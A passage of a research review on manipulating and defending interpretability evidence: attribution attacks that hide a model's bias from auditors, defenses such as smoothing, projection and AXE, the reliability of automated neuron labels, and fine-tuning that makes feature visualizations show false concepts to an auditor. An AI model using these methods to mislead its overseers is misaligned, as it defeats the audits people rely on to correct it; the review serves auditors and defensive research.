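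Without such an incentive, the explanation depends on accidents such as the random start of training or the order of the data, and there is no reason to expect these to favor an informative explanation. Different attribution methods often disagree about models that nobody has tampered with, so disagreement alone does not show an auditor that someone has cheated. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that they ranked the inputs identically.

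Each of these attacks was designed for a particular kind of explanation and worked inconsistently on others. The steep second network that dominated BERT's gradients would have had no effect on LIME or SHAP, which do not use gradients, and the model that fooled LIME did not fool SHAP. Wang and colleagues thought a tailored technique could probably fool each method, but they did not know whether one model could fool them all.

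## Which defenses for attribution explanations worked?

Several defenses made attributions harder to manipulate, but few were tested against an attacker who knew about them. Baniecki and Biecek list 21 papers on defenses, most of which respond to a specific attack. Stopping an existing attack is weak evidence that a defense works, because the attacker may only need to adapt the attack to the defense. A fairer test uses an attacker who knows how the defense works and designs the attack around it.

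The defenses also work in different ways. Some limit how sharply an explanation can change between similar inputs. Others discard the part of the explanation that training does not determine, or stop LIME and SHAP from relying on records of people who could not exist. A few leave the explanation unchanged and test it.

### Smoothing the explanation

The bound that Dombrowski and colleagues derived for changed inputs, β × C × s, suggests lowering β, the abruptness with which the network's units switch on. They replaced the usual units with a rounded version called softplus:

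softplus(x) = (1/β) × ln(1 + e^(βx))

The slope of this function rises from 0 to 1 and never changes faster than β/4. It climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 as x increases by 0.44 when β = 10, and by 4.4 when β = 1. The auditor copies the network, gives the copy softplus units with β at about 1, and computes the explanation from the copy. The original network still makes the predictions, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the explanation describes a slightly different network.

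Averaging over noise, as SmoothGrad does, has a similar effect. Suppose a single unit has a slope of 0 to the left of a kink and 1 to the right. For an input just left of the kink, the gradient is 0, but nearly half of the input's noisy copies land on the right, so their average slope is close to one half. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that in a one-layer network, averaging over infinitely many copies with a suitable bell-shaped noise gives exactly the softplus slope. In deeper networks, they only observed that SmoothGrad and softplus maps look alike. Softplus needs one forward and backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

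Both methods restored the original maps of manipulated images. Dombrowski and colleagues then tested an informed attacker who optimized the image against the smoothed explanation. Both smoothed explanations held up much better than the unsmoothed one. But softplus units are not enough by themselves. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* that earlier attacks had succeeded on networks that used them. With a large β, a softplus unit is almost as sharp as the unit it replaces.

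Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, replaced the average over noisy copies with an estimate of the median, because a few extreme copies can greatly shift an average. For each pixel, they computed a range that probably contains the median score and averaged only the scores inside it. Ten copies were enough to cut the variation of a gradient map by more than half.

They then ran the most informative test of any smoothing method. The usual attacker alters an image until its map resembles a chosen target. The informed attacker also optimizes against the median map, using the defender's settings. The table shows the average distance between the resulting map and the attacker's target over 100 images, so a higher number means a less successful attack. CAM builds its map from activations late in the network, and MASK searches for a small region that matters to the prediction.

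| Attribution method | No defense | Median, unaware attacker | Median, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.093 | 0.279 | 0.171 |
| LRP | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| MASK | 0.145 | 0.167 | 0.165 |

For CAM, an attacker who knew about the defense could undo more than half of its effect. Knowing about it made little difference for the other two methods, although the defense had little effect on MASK to begin with. These distances show only that the attacker missed the target, and a map far from the target can still be wrong. On ordinary images, the median made the maps slightly less faithful. For one method, a combined score based on adding and deleting the highest-ranked pixels fell from 0.47 to 0.43.

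### Training for low curvature

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, moved the repair into training, so that the network itself bends less. They worked with the Hessian, a table of numbers that records how fast each part of the gradient changes as each part of the input changes. If the overall size of the Hessian is at most H everywhere, and a path of length L connects two images, then:

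change in gradient ≤ H × L

With H = 2 and two images 0.1 apart, the gradient can't change by more than 0.2, whatever the attacker does. The path between the images can be a straight line, so folds in the contour don't loosen this bound as they did the earlier one.

The researchers reduced the Hessian in three ways. They used softplus units during training, they used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and they penalized the Hessian directly:

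total loss = ordinary loss + ζ × (size of the Hessian)²

Computing the Hessian exactly takes one backward pass through the network for every input pixel. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), which compares several of these penalties, uses the exact version only on three tabular datasets. Dombrowski and colleagues instead estimated the Hessian's size by multiplying the gradient by a random vector to get a single number, then measuring how sensitive that number was to the input. On average, the square of this sensitivity equals the squared size of the Hessian.

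They tested the result on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by adding random noise to the images and comparing the maps before and after. With all three measures, the correlation between the two maps rose from 0.32 to 0.73 for the gradient, from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP. Accuracy also rose, from 85.8 to 88.2 percent, because weight decay helps a network handle new images. A penalty ten thousand times as strong raised the gradient's correlation to 0.90 but lowered accuracy to 82.7 percent.

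Random noise is a much weaker test than an attack that searches for the worst possible change, and the theorem linking the Hessian to the weights gives too loose a bound to guarantee protection against such an attack. The bound multiplies together the sizes of the weights in every layer. For six fully connected layers with weights of size 11 and β = 10, it exceeds 8 trillion. The networks in the experiment had six layers and weights of about that size on average, yet their measured Hessian averaged about 92 before the penalty and 18 after it. The theorem correctly predicts which measures help, but the evidence that they protect explanations comes from measurements on particular images.

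A low β is no guarantee on its own either, because anyone can rewrite a softplus network with a different β and rescaled weights without changing its outputs. Dombrowski and colleagues found that ordinary training doesn't do this, but a developer could do it deliberately.

Tang and colleagues did test their training method against optimized changes. They trained networks to give the same prediction after small steps at right angles to the gradient, which keeps the gradient's direction steady without needing the Hessian. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, they allowed the attacker fairly large changes and compared the ranking of pixels before and after. The rank correlation was 0.69 with their training and 0.54 with softplus units alone. Accuracy was 87.0 percent when they trained against these larger changes and 88.4 percent when they trained against the smallest changes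 they tried.

In the example by Anders and colleagues, a bank hid its discrimination by adding a column for taxes. Low curvature would not have exposed the bank, because its altered formula is linear. The Hessian is zero and the gradient is the same for every applicant, so the explanation is stable but still misleading. Although reducing curvature helps against an outsider who alters inputs, it does little against a developer who chooses the weights.

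### Removing the free directions

Anders and colleagues repaired the explanation by projecting the gradient onto the surface of realistic inputs. This kept the part of the gradient that runs along the surface and removed the rest, which training leaves undetermined.

In the bank's altered formula, projection removes the part of the weights that matters only if income and taxes move independently. Gender keeps its weight of 0.9, while the huge weights for income and taxes shrink to 0.086 and 0.034. Projecting the original formula gives the same three numbers. Gender again has by far the largest weight, so the auditor sees the discrimination.

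The repair also has a drawback in this example, because the projected explanation gives taxes some credit even though the original formula ignored them. Nobody could tell from real applicants' records whether the bank uses income or taxes, so the explanation can't separate them either.

Under this defense, any two models that agree everywhere on the surface provably get identical projected gradients. This guarantee requires agreement on the whole surface, not just at the points in a dataset, and projection would not remove a fine ripple that runs along the surface. Anders and colleagues therefore tried an informed attack, training networks to manipulate the projected maps directly. These maps were considerably harder to manipulate than ordinary ones, even after the researchers more than doubled the weight that the attack placed on the explanation.

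The practical difficulty is finding the surface. For FashionMNIST, the researchers took each picture's nearest neighbors in the training data and fitted a flat 30-dimensional patch through them. This failed on CIFAR-10, where the nearest neighbors of a photograph are not slight variations of it. They instead had to train a separate network for each class to compress and rebuild its images, then use it to work out which small changes were realistic. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They described doing the same for ImageNet's larger photographs as expensive and challenging, and left it for later work.

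### Asking realistic questions

The attack on LIME and SHAP by Slack and colleagues fails when its detector can't distinguish artificial records from real ones. Baniecki and Biecek describe several defenses that therefore make the artificial records more realistic. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja produced the artificial records for both LIME and SHAP with data generators that imitate the real dataset. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues had SHAP draw its replacement values from records similar to the one it was explaining.

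Blesch and colleagues used knockoffs for SHAP. A knockoff is a synthetic stand-in for a column that keeps its statistical relationships with the other columns but adds no information about the outcome. When SHAP leaves out a person's age, it substitutes the knockoff value, which is less likely to create an impossible record.

In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022), Carmichael and Scheirer tried to detect the attack rather than change the sampling. Their method scores how unusual each record is, given the model's decision on it, by comparing it with its nearest neighbors. If the scores of the artificial records are distributed very differently from those of the real ones, the auditor has evidence that the model treats the two differently. The auditor can then remove the most unusual records and compute the explanation from the rest. According to the survey, this detected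 the attack and partly restored the original explanation.

Baniecki and Biecek pair all of these defenses with the original attack and describe no test against an attacker who retrained the detector on the improved records. The generators give some reason for optimism, because no detector, however well informed its designer, could do better than chance if the artificial records had exactly the same distribution as the real ones. The protection is therefore as good as the generator, and a good generator is hard to build for data with many related columns. A fixed threshold for unusual records offers no such guarantee, because an attacker who knows the threshold can misbehave just below it.

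In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) combined LIME and SHAP by multiplying their scores for each column. They hoped the combined method would resist mediocre detectors, as LIME does, and lose accuracy more gradually as detectors improved, as SHAP does. On the COMPAS data, its explanations stayed more than 80 percent accurate until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then gradually got worse.

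The improvement over LIME is smaller than it sounds. When Chauhan and colleagues repeated the original experiment, LIME also began to fail at about 0.75, so the combined method starts to fail no later than LIME does, though it then degrades more slowly. They did not build an attack aimed at the combination, and acknowledged that without one they could not compare it fairly with LIME and SHAP. Multiplying the scores also has a weakness, because an attacker who gets either method to give race a score of zero makes the product zero, whatever the other method finds.

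### Testing the explanation itself

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple check on attribution methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, a few layers at a time, and checked whether its explanation maps changed. In a second version, they trained the network on randomly shuffled labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the weights or labels are randomized. According to Gan and colleagues' summary, many methods kept highlighting the edges of objects, much as a simple edge detector would. These maps had looked convincing because people also pay attention to edges.

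The check takes little compute, but it tests the explanation method, not a particular model. A plain gradient depends on the weights, so it changes when someone scrambles them. It would also change in a network that a developer had trained to mislead, so passing the check isn't evidence that the developer was honest.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes AXE, a test for judging individual explanations when nobody knows the right answer. AXE finds the real records most similar to the applicant's, comparing only the columns that the explanation ranks highest. It then uses the model's decisions on these neighbors to predict its decision on the applicant. If the model decides by race and the explanation ranks race first, the neighbors will be of the applicant's race and will have received the same decision. If the explanation ranks an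 irrelevant column first, the model's decisions on the neighbors will be mixed. AXE uses only real records, so a model gains nothing by behaving differently on artificial ones.

The researchers rebuilt the models that Slack and colleagues had designed to hide bias and wrote honest and misleading explanations for them by hand. The honest explanations ranked the protected characteristic first, while the misleading ones ranked a harmless column first. AXE scored the honest explanations higher in all ten cases. For a COMPAS model built to fool SHAP, honest explanations scored 0.97 and misleading ones 0.76.

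The paper compares AXE with two older tests. One alters the columns an explanation ranks as important, the other alters those it ranks as unimportant, and both measure how much the model's output changes. The first failed in three of the ten cases and the second in seven. For the same COMPAS model, altering race changed the output by 0.006 on average, while altering the harmless column changed it by 0.035. The older tests create artificial records much as LIME and SHAP do, so a model that fools those methods can also fool the tests.

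AXE's ten out of ten is a good result, but the study tested it only against an attack that targeted something else. AXE also has a foreseeable weakness, because it measures how well a column predicts the model's decisions, not whether the model uses that column. If a postcode almost always reveals an applicant's race, an explanation that ranks postcode first will score nearly as well as one that ranks race first. In the COMPAS test, the harmless column was unrelated to race, so the two were easy to tell apart. AXE also compares only the explanations it is given, so an auditor would need to score many candidates, including some that the developer would rather not suggest.

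### What the guarantees cover

A certified explanation comes with a proof that no attack within a stated range can change it beyond a stated amount, whatever the attacker knows. In their survey, Baniecki and Biecek describe certificates for neural networks by Liu and colleagues and by Wicker and colleagues, which prove that no misleading explanation exists within a given set of inputs or model weights. Wicker and colleagues worked with tables of credit and income data and with small images, while Liu and colleagues used a larger image classifier. Neither group tested language models. Baniecki and Biecek also found no clear defense against attacks specific to language or attacks on concept-based explanations.

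A certificate proves that an explanation is stable, not that it is faithful. The bank's linear formula would be certified as perfectly stable against changed inputs. A certificate that covers changed weights offers more protection, but only for weights near those of the certified model, so it doesn't cover a developer who trains a very different model from the start.

Projection therefore has a guarantee if the auditor knows the data surface, and certificates have one if the attack stays within the certified range. The curvature methods have a theoretical guarantee, but it is far too loose to use for networks like those in the CIFAR-10 experiment, so the evidence that they work in practice comes from tests. Realistic sampling gets closer to a guarantee as the generator improves. Query detection, SHLIME and AXE have been shown to work only against attackers who did not adapt to them. Of all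 these defenses, projection comes closest to removing the freedom that a dishonest developer exploits, but Anders and colleagues applied it only to images of up to 32 by 32 pixels.

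## How accurate are automated labels when nothing is working against them?

Automated labels contain many errors that have nothing to do with gaming. Estimates of these errors in models that nobody had tampered with vary widely. In one test, even the best-scoring labels missed half of the text that made a neuron fire. In another, labels predicted a neuron's firing with 95 percent accuracy. These ordinary errors limit what an overseer can conclude, because a label that training has made misleading looks just like one that was wrong from the start.

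### How a label depends on the corpus

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues read the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT. Each neuron seemed to stand for one simple concept, but when they repeated the experiment on the same model with a different dataset, the concepts changed. A 2023 survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

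The researchers traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the corpora, which cover only a small part of the range of sentences people could write. The same direction might separate sport from politics in news articles and complaints from praise in customer emails, and each label would be accurate for its own corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguish directions that have a meaning within one dataset from directions that mean the same thing everywhere. According to the survey, BERT also has some directions of the second kind, so the illusion doesn't make every label worthless.

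A labeling corpus can also miss a feature. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,850 SAE features of the small open model Gemma 2 2B that a public database listed as dead because they had never fired on the database's corpus. The researchers identified the words each feature would make the model more or less likely to write, then built prompts from those words. The prompts activated 62 percent of the dead features in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of the model adds its results, but only 9 percent of those inside the layers. Most of the activated features fired on a single token at the very start of a text, which is an unusual input, so they may never matter in ordinary use.

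### High scores on wrong labels

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 neurons in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They sampled 300 labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8, among the highest in the set. For each label, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that the label covered and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire and checked whether the label covered it.

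The neurons fired on 64 percent of the text their labels covered, and the labels covered 50 percent of the text that made the neurons fire. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labeled as responding to color words, fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". These labels were far better than randomly assigned ones, which almost never fit. But within this group, labels with higher simulation scores did no better on the new test.

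A short calculation by Huang and colleagues explains how such labels could score so well. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers. OpenAI computed the simulation score on ten excerpts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. The strong excerpts all contain "2000", so the error can only show up if a random excerpt contains "2001". If a share *p* of the corpus does, the chance of that is:

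1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one excerpt in 1,000 mentions 2001, the label would get a perfect score about 99.5 percent of the time. The score therefore rarely reflects mistakes about rare text, which is the text that matters most to an overseer looking for unusual behavior.

Some labels are also too vague to be right or wrong. More than 30 percent of OpenAI's labels contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". The "related food items" could be Italian food in general or the ingredients of a pizza, and the two readings predict different activations.

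### What makes a feature fire and what it does

Most labels describe a feature's input side, the text that makes it fire. A feature also has an output side, its effect on what the model writes next, and the two can be quite different. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog version of work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, gives the example of a feature that fires on dangerous requests and makes the model more likely to refuse them. An overseer who read only the label "dangerous requests" might mistake this safeguard for a sign of trouble.

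Huang and colleagues tested whether labels identify the neurons that affect a model's output by swapping activations between prompts. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a group of neurons carries the year, giving them the values they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran similar tests on number comparisons, verb tenses and capital cities. Neurons chosen by their labels usually had no more effect than neurons chosen at random, though number labels did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activity closely tracked the concept had much stronger effects, so the layers did contain neurons that mattered, but the labels failed to identify them.

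Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed two ways to write output-side labels. The cheaper one uses the table U that the model itself applies at its last step to turn activations into a score for every possible next token:

token scores = U × norm(d)

Here d is the feature's direction and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The labeler gets the tokens with the highest and lowest scores and describes what they have in common. Computing the scores takes a single multiplication and no corpus. The other method strengthens the feature while the model reads 32 random prompts and gives the labeler the tokens whose scores changed most.

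The researchers tested output-side labels by having the model write text with the labeled feature strengthened, and again with each of two random features strengthened instead. A judge model then picked the text that best matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Output-side labels did better than ordinary ones on this test but worse at predicting what makes the feature fire, and both differences were often large. Labels that drew on both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests, though the researchers call the output test fairly noisy.

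They also compared the two labels for 100 features that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output-side label was a more general version of the other. For another 23, the two labels described different halves of one function. One of these features fired on words such as "election" and "inauguration" and promoted words such as "year" and "day", as in "election year". For the remaining 13, the labels had no clear connection. An ordinary label can therefore be accurate and still leave out how the feature affects the model's output.

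Output-side labels have gaps too. They can only describe effects that show up in particular tokens, so they might miss a feature that contributed to deception without favoring any particular words. The method that uses less compute also does worse in a model's early layers, whose results pass through many more steps before they reach the output.

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) labeled all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by what makes them fire. On automated tests, the labels were about as good as a human expert's. But they can leave out what a neuron does to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship program at Anthropic, describes a neuron whose label doesn't mention John, even though the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John" when a prompt is about the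 password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel.

The John neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, because password cracking and the Gospels have nothing in common, but its output does one thing. Neurons tend to be simpler on the output side because a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, and only the amount and sign vary. That vector could still promote several unrelated ideas together, but Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their result suggests that some labels are poor because the labeler examined the neuron's inputs instead of its output, which is easier to fix than a neuron that does many unrelated things.

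### Four ways to grade a label

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) brought tests of both sides together in *FADE*, which gives each label four separate grades.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether sentences written to fit the label activate the feature more than ordinary text |
| Responsiveness | Whether the feature fires more strongly on real text that fits the label than on real text that doesn't |
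| Purity | Whether nearly all the real text that strongly activates the feature fits the label |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the feature's strength makes the model write more about the labeled concept |

Clarity and responsiveness both come from comparing pairs of texts, one that fits the label and one that doesn't. If P is the share of pairs in which the fitting text produces the stronger activation, the score is |2P − 1|. It is 0 when P is one half, as it would be by chance, and 0.8 when P is 0.9. Purity is an average precision, which falls whenever text that doesn't fit the label ranks among the strongest activations. For faithfulness, the researchers count how often the concept appears in the model's writing with the feature switched off, and how often it appears at the most effective strength they tried:

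faithfulness = (best − off) / (1 − off)

If the concept appears in 10 percent of texts with the feature off and in 55 percent at the best setting, faithfulness is (0.55 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.5. If no setting raises the percentage, faithfulness is 0.

Separate grades show what is wrong with a label. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was only "belt". The label scored high on responsiveness and purity because the real text that activated the feature did contain the word "belt". It scored low on clarity because a model asked to write about belts seldom produces that expression. Another feature responded strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, so its label had low purity.

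Puri and colleagues then graded Choi and colleagues' labels for 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in one layer of Llama. Many labels had high simulation scores but low purity. The top tenth by simulation score were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. This is probably because Choi and colleagues had trained their labeler on labels picked for their simulation scores, so optimizing for one test made the labels worse on another, even with no change to the subject model. Puri and colleagues wrote new labels that were slightly less clear but much better on responsiveness and purity.

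The grades depend on a language model that judges whether a text fits a label. FADE's usual judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93 percent of the texts that GPT-4o rated as not fitting and 79 percent of those it rated as clearly fitting, but on only 45 percent of partial fits. FADE drops partial fits when it computes responsiveness and purity, which makes those grades more reliable but means they don't cover borderline cases.

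### Good labels for untrained networks

Heap and colleagues (2025) found that labeling scores barely separate trained language models from models with random weights, so a network that has learned nothing can still produce features with labels that score well. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare results like this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many points without correcting for chance.

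The labels for the random networks can still be correct. Even a random network turns each token into its own characteristic list of numbers, so an SAE may find a direction that is strong for "Tuesday". "The word Tuesday" is then a correct label that will pass detection and fuzzing, but it describes a pattern in the text that the random network merely preserved. A high score therefore shows that a label fits a feature, but not whether the model learned the feature or uses it.

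Adebayo and colleagues ran the same kind of check on saliency maps by scrambling a network's weights to see whether the maps changed. Meloux and colleagues want researchers to compare every explanation with explicit alternatives and to report how uncertain it is. A simple version for labels would report how far a score exceeds a random network's score. If a trained model's features averaged 0.80 and a random network's averaged 0.75, most of the 0.80 would have come from the text and the method.

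### Labelers that run experiments

The labelers described so far get one set of excerpts and write one label. Newer systems use agents, which are language models that can run tests and revise their work. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) present one such system, InterpAgent, in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. It keeps several rival labels for a feature. For each label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs them through the subject model, and revises the label where it fails. If two quite different labels do equally well, the system reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026) allows for polysemanticity from the start by sorting the evidence about a neuron into groups and labeling each group separately.

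Testing can correct large mistakes in labels. One feature's original label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but InterpAgent found that the feature responded to informal French.

The overall results are weaker evidence for refining labels than they look. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked each original label against up to four refined ones, and a refined label came first for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if four refined labels and one original were all equally good, a refined label would still come first 80 percent of the time, which is close to the results for Gemini and Claude. With GPT-4o mini, which accounted for 1,600 of the 1,960 features, the original label came first for 37 percent, so it did better than a typical refined one.

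In *automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked where ordinary labels fail before building a similar agent. They rejected 19 of the 50 labels (38 percent) that EleutherAI's open-source library wrote for SAE features of Gemma 2 2B. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described inputs when the feature was about predicting the next token. Three were unclear or too long, and two were wrong, including one that described "short substrings" when the feature fired on tokens ending in "u". The researchers used their own standards, which included readability, so the 38 percent is not purely a measure of factual error.

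Their agent could write test prompts, strengthen features and look up which tokens a feature promotes. On 27 features, its labels averaged 81.6 percent across three automated tests, compared with 83.8 percent for the ordinary labels. Labels from human experts with similar tools scored 67.6 percent. For one feature, the experts' label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59 percent on detection, while the ordinary label mentioned only "so far" and scored 97.5 percent.

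Parkhamchuk and Payne conclude that careful labels score worse because the scoring model handles qualifications poorly. The experts may also have been less accurate than they thought, since only manual checks support their labels. Either way, the test influenced the labels. The agent rarely checked what a feature does to the output, because doing so didn't raise its score, and its labels came to resemble the ordinary ones as the researchers adjusted its instructions. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label scored higher than both. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so a million features would cost at least $390,000, compared with about $200 for the basic pipeline.

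### Are labels becoming good enough?

The best results so far come from the interpretability company Goodfire. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had agents study and describe neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A judge model given only a neuron's description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When the researchers switched neurons off, the model's predictions got worse. Filling in the activations that a judge predicted from the descriptions repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

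The repair test is more informative than a simulation score because it shows that the description captures activity the model depends on. The written text is also encouraging because the descriptions carried over to text that wasn't in the corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found that a neuron's apparent meaning could fail to hold in new text.

In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who started OpenAI's labeling project and also worked on the Goodfire paper, recalls that in 2023 only about 1.7 percent of neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Preliminary checks of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, suggest that about 90 percent of its neurons have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

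Cammarata also disputes that superposition explains most mixed neurons, and proposes that they start with one concept and extend to related ones. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In another case, a labeling tool reported several unrelated functions for a neuron about the Titanic. The neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. If that is typical, better tools will fix many bad labels. However, Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single function.

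Labels are already of some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their automated labels, the excerpts that activated them most strongly and their effects on the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that researchers had deliberately trained into models. This is an advance for an overseer who doesn't yet know what to look for and so has no examples to train a classifier on.

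However, Goodfire's 95 percent figure comes from a comparison with random text, which is an easy test. The label "places in the American West" would pass for a neuron that responds to Colorado, because random text is rarely about the American West. A test that required telling Colorado from Utah would be much harder. Tigges and colleagues also found a Colorado neuron with a second, rare role involving tornadoes, which a test on typical examples could easily miss.

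The descriptions also work best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that these are the ones that matter, because setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replies that this result comes from a single model, and tests 23 others with the same 2.9 percent limit on the increase in error. Gemma 3 models had to keep between 21.5 and 37.9 percent of their neurons on each token, compared with 7.8 percent in Goodfire's test. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. An overseer of a large model may therefore have many more labels to read for every token.

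An average over ordinary text also barely reflects rare behavior. If a model misbehaved on one passage in a million and used weak activations to do it, removing those activations would hardly change the average error. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) answers Goodfire by citing the original reasons for this research, which included anticipating problems nobody has yet seen in use. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that more than 98 percent of a feature's activations lie below the strongest ones, and that these weaker activations look different and much noisier.

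## Can a feature be made to look as if it represents something else?

A feature in an image classifier can be made to look as if it represents something else. In 2023 and 2024, three research groups altered networks so that the evidence about a feature pointed to the wrong concept, while the networks classified photographs almost as well as before. All three groups were trying to mislead a hypothetical auditor, as the researchers who manipulated attributions had done. For language models, the closest evidence comes from changing inputs rather than weights. Studies of ordinary fine-tuning mostly find that features stay readable afterward.

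### Synthetic pictures of a unit

A unit in an image network is a neuron, or a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. Researchers often describe a unit with a feature visualization. To make one, a program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until the unit responds as strongly as possible. Researchers then interpret the picture as showing what the unit detects.

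These pictures don't look like photographs at any step, so a network can treat the two differently. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, exploited this in two ways. They added a small circuit to the image classifier Inception-V1, with a detector that distinguished photographs from synthetic pictures with 99.5 percent accuracy. For a photograph, the circuit passed on the unit's usual response. For a synthetic picture, it passed on the response of some other unit, so the visualization of a unit that responds to feathers could show a donut. When the researchers replaced the other unit with a pattern of their own, the visualization could be the Mona Lisa. They did this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

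The other method needed no detector, because a visualization usually activates a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added parts to ResNet-50 that stay at zero until the unit's response exceeds anything photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same visualization, and the model's accuracy didn't change.

An auditor who inspects the structure of such a network could notice the added parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, removed that clue by fine-tuning the existing weights instead. Their loss has two parts, like the one Heo and colleagues used for attributions:

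total loss = α × preservation loss + (1 − α) × manipulation loss

The preservation loss is low when activations on real images don't change. The manipulation loss is low when the unit's responses to synthetic images lead the program from its starting noise to a picture the researchers chose. Photographs are unlike these synthetic images, so training can change how the unit responds to the synthetic images with little effect on how it responds to photographs.

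Bareeva and colleagues tried this on the ResNet-50 unit for wolf spiders, aiming to make its visualization look like a picture of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. They measured similarity to that picture on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.69, and the network's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 75.1 percent. The unit still separated wolf spiders from other images perfectly. Putting more weight on the manipulation raised similarity to 0.72 but cut accuracy to 71.5 percent. With still more weight, both fell. At the highest weight, the network could hardly classify anything, and the visualization was no closer to the Dalmatian than at the start.

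They also turned CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, into a weapon detector trained with deliberately false labels to classify assault rifles as harmless. The feature for assault rifles was a direction in activation space, like the features of an SAE. Its visualization clearly showed a rifle, so an auditor who traced the detector's decisions back to this feature could have found the fault. After the manipulation, the visualization showed a penguin, and its similarity to the target photograph had risen from 0.60 to 0.88. The feature still picked out rifles perfectly. The detector still classified every rifle as harmless, and it recognized 98.0 percent of other weapons, down from 99.3 percent.

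Larger networks were easier to manipulate. Bareeva and colleagues changed the visualization of a "cat" unit into a goldfish in 16 versions of one network that differed in depth and width. The narrowest versions lost 30 to 51 points of accuracy. The widest lost only 2 to 5, and their visualizations matched the goldfish more closely. Pruthi and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern with attention.

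### Why the strongest response reveals so little

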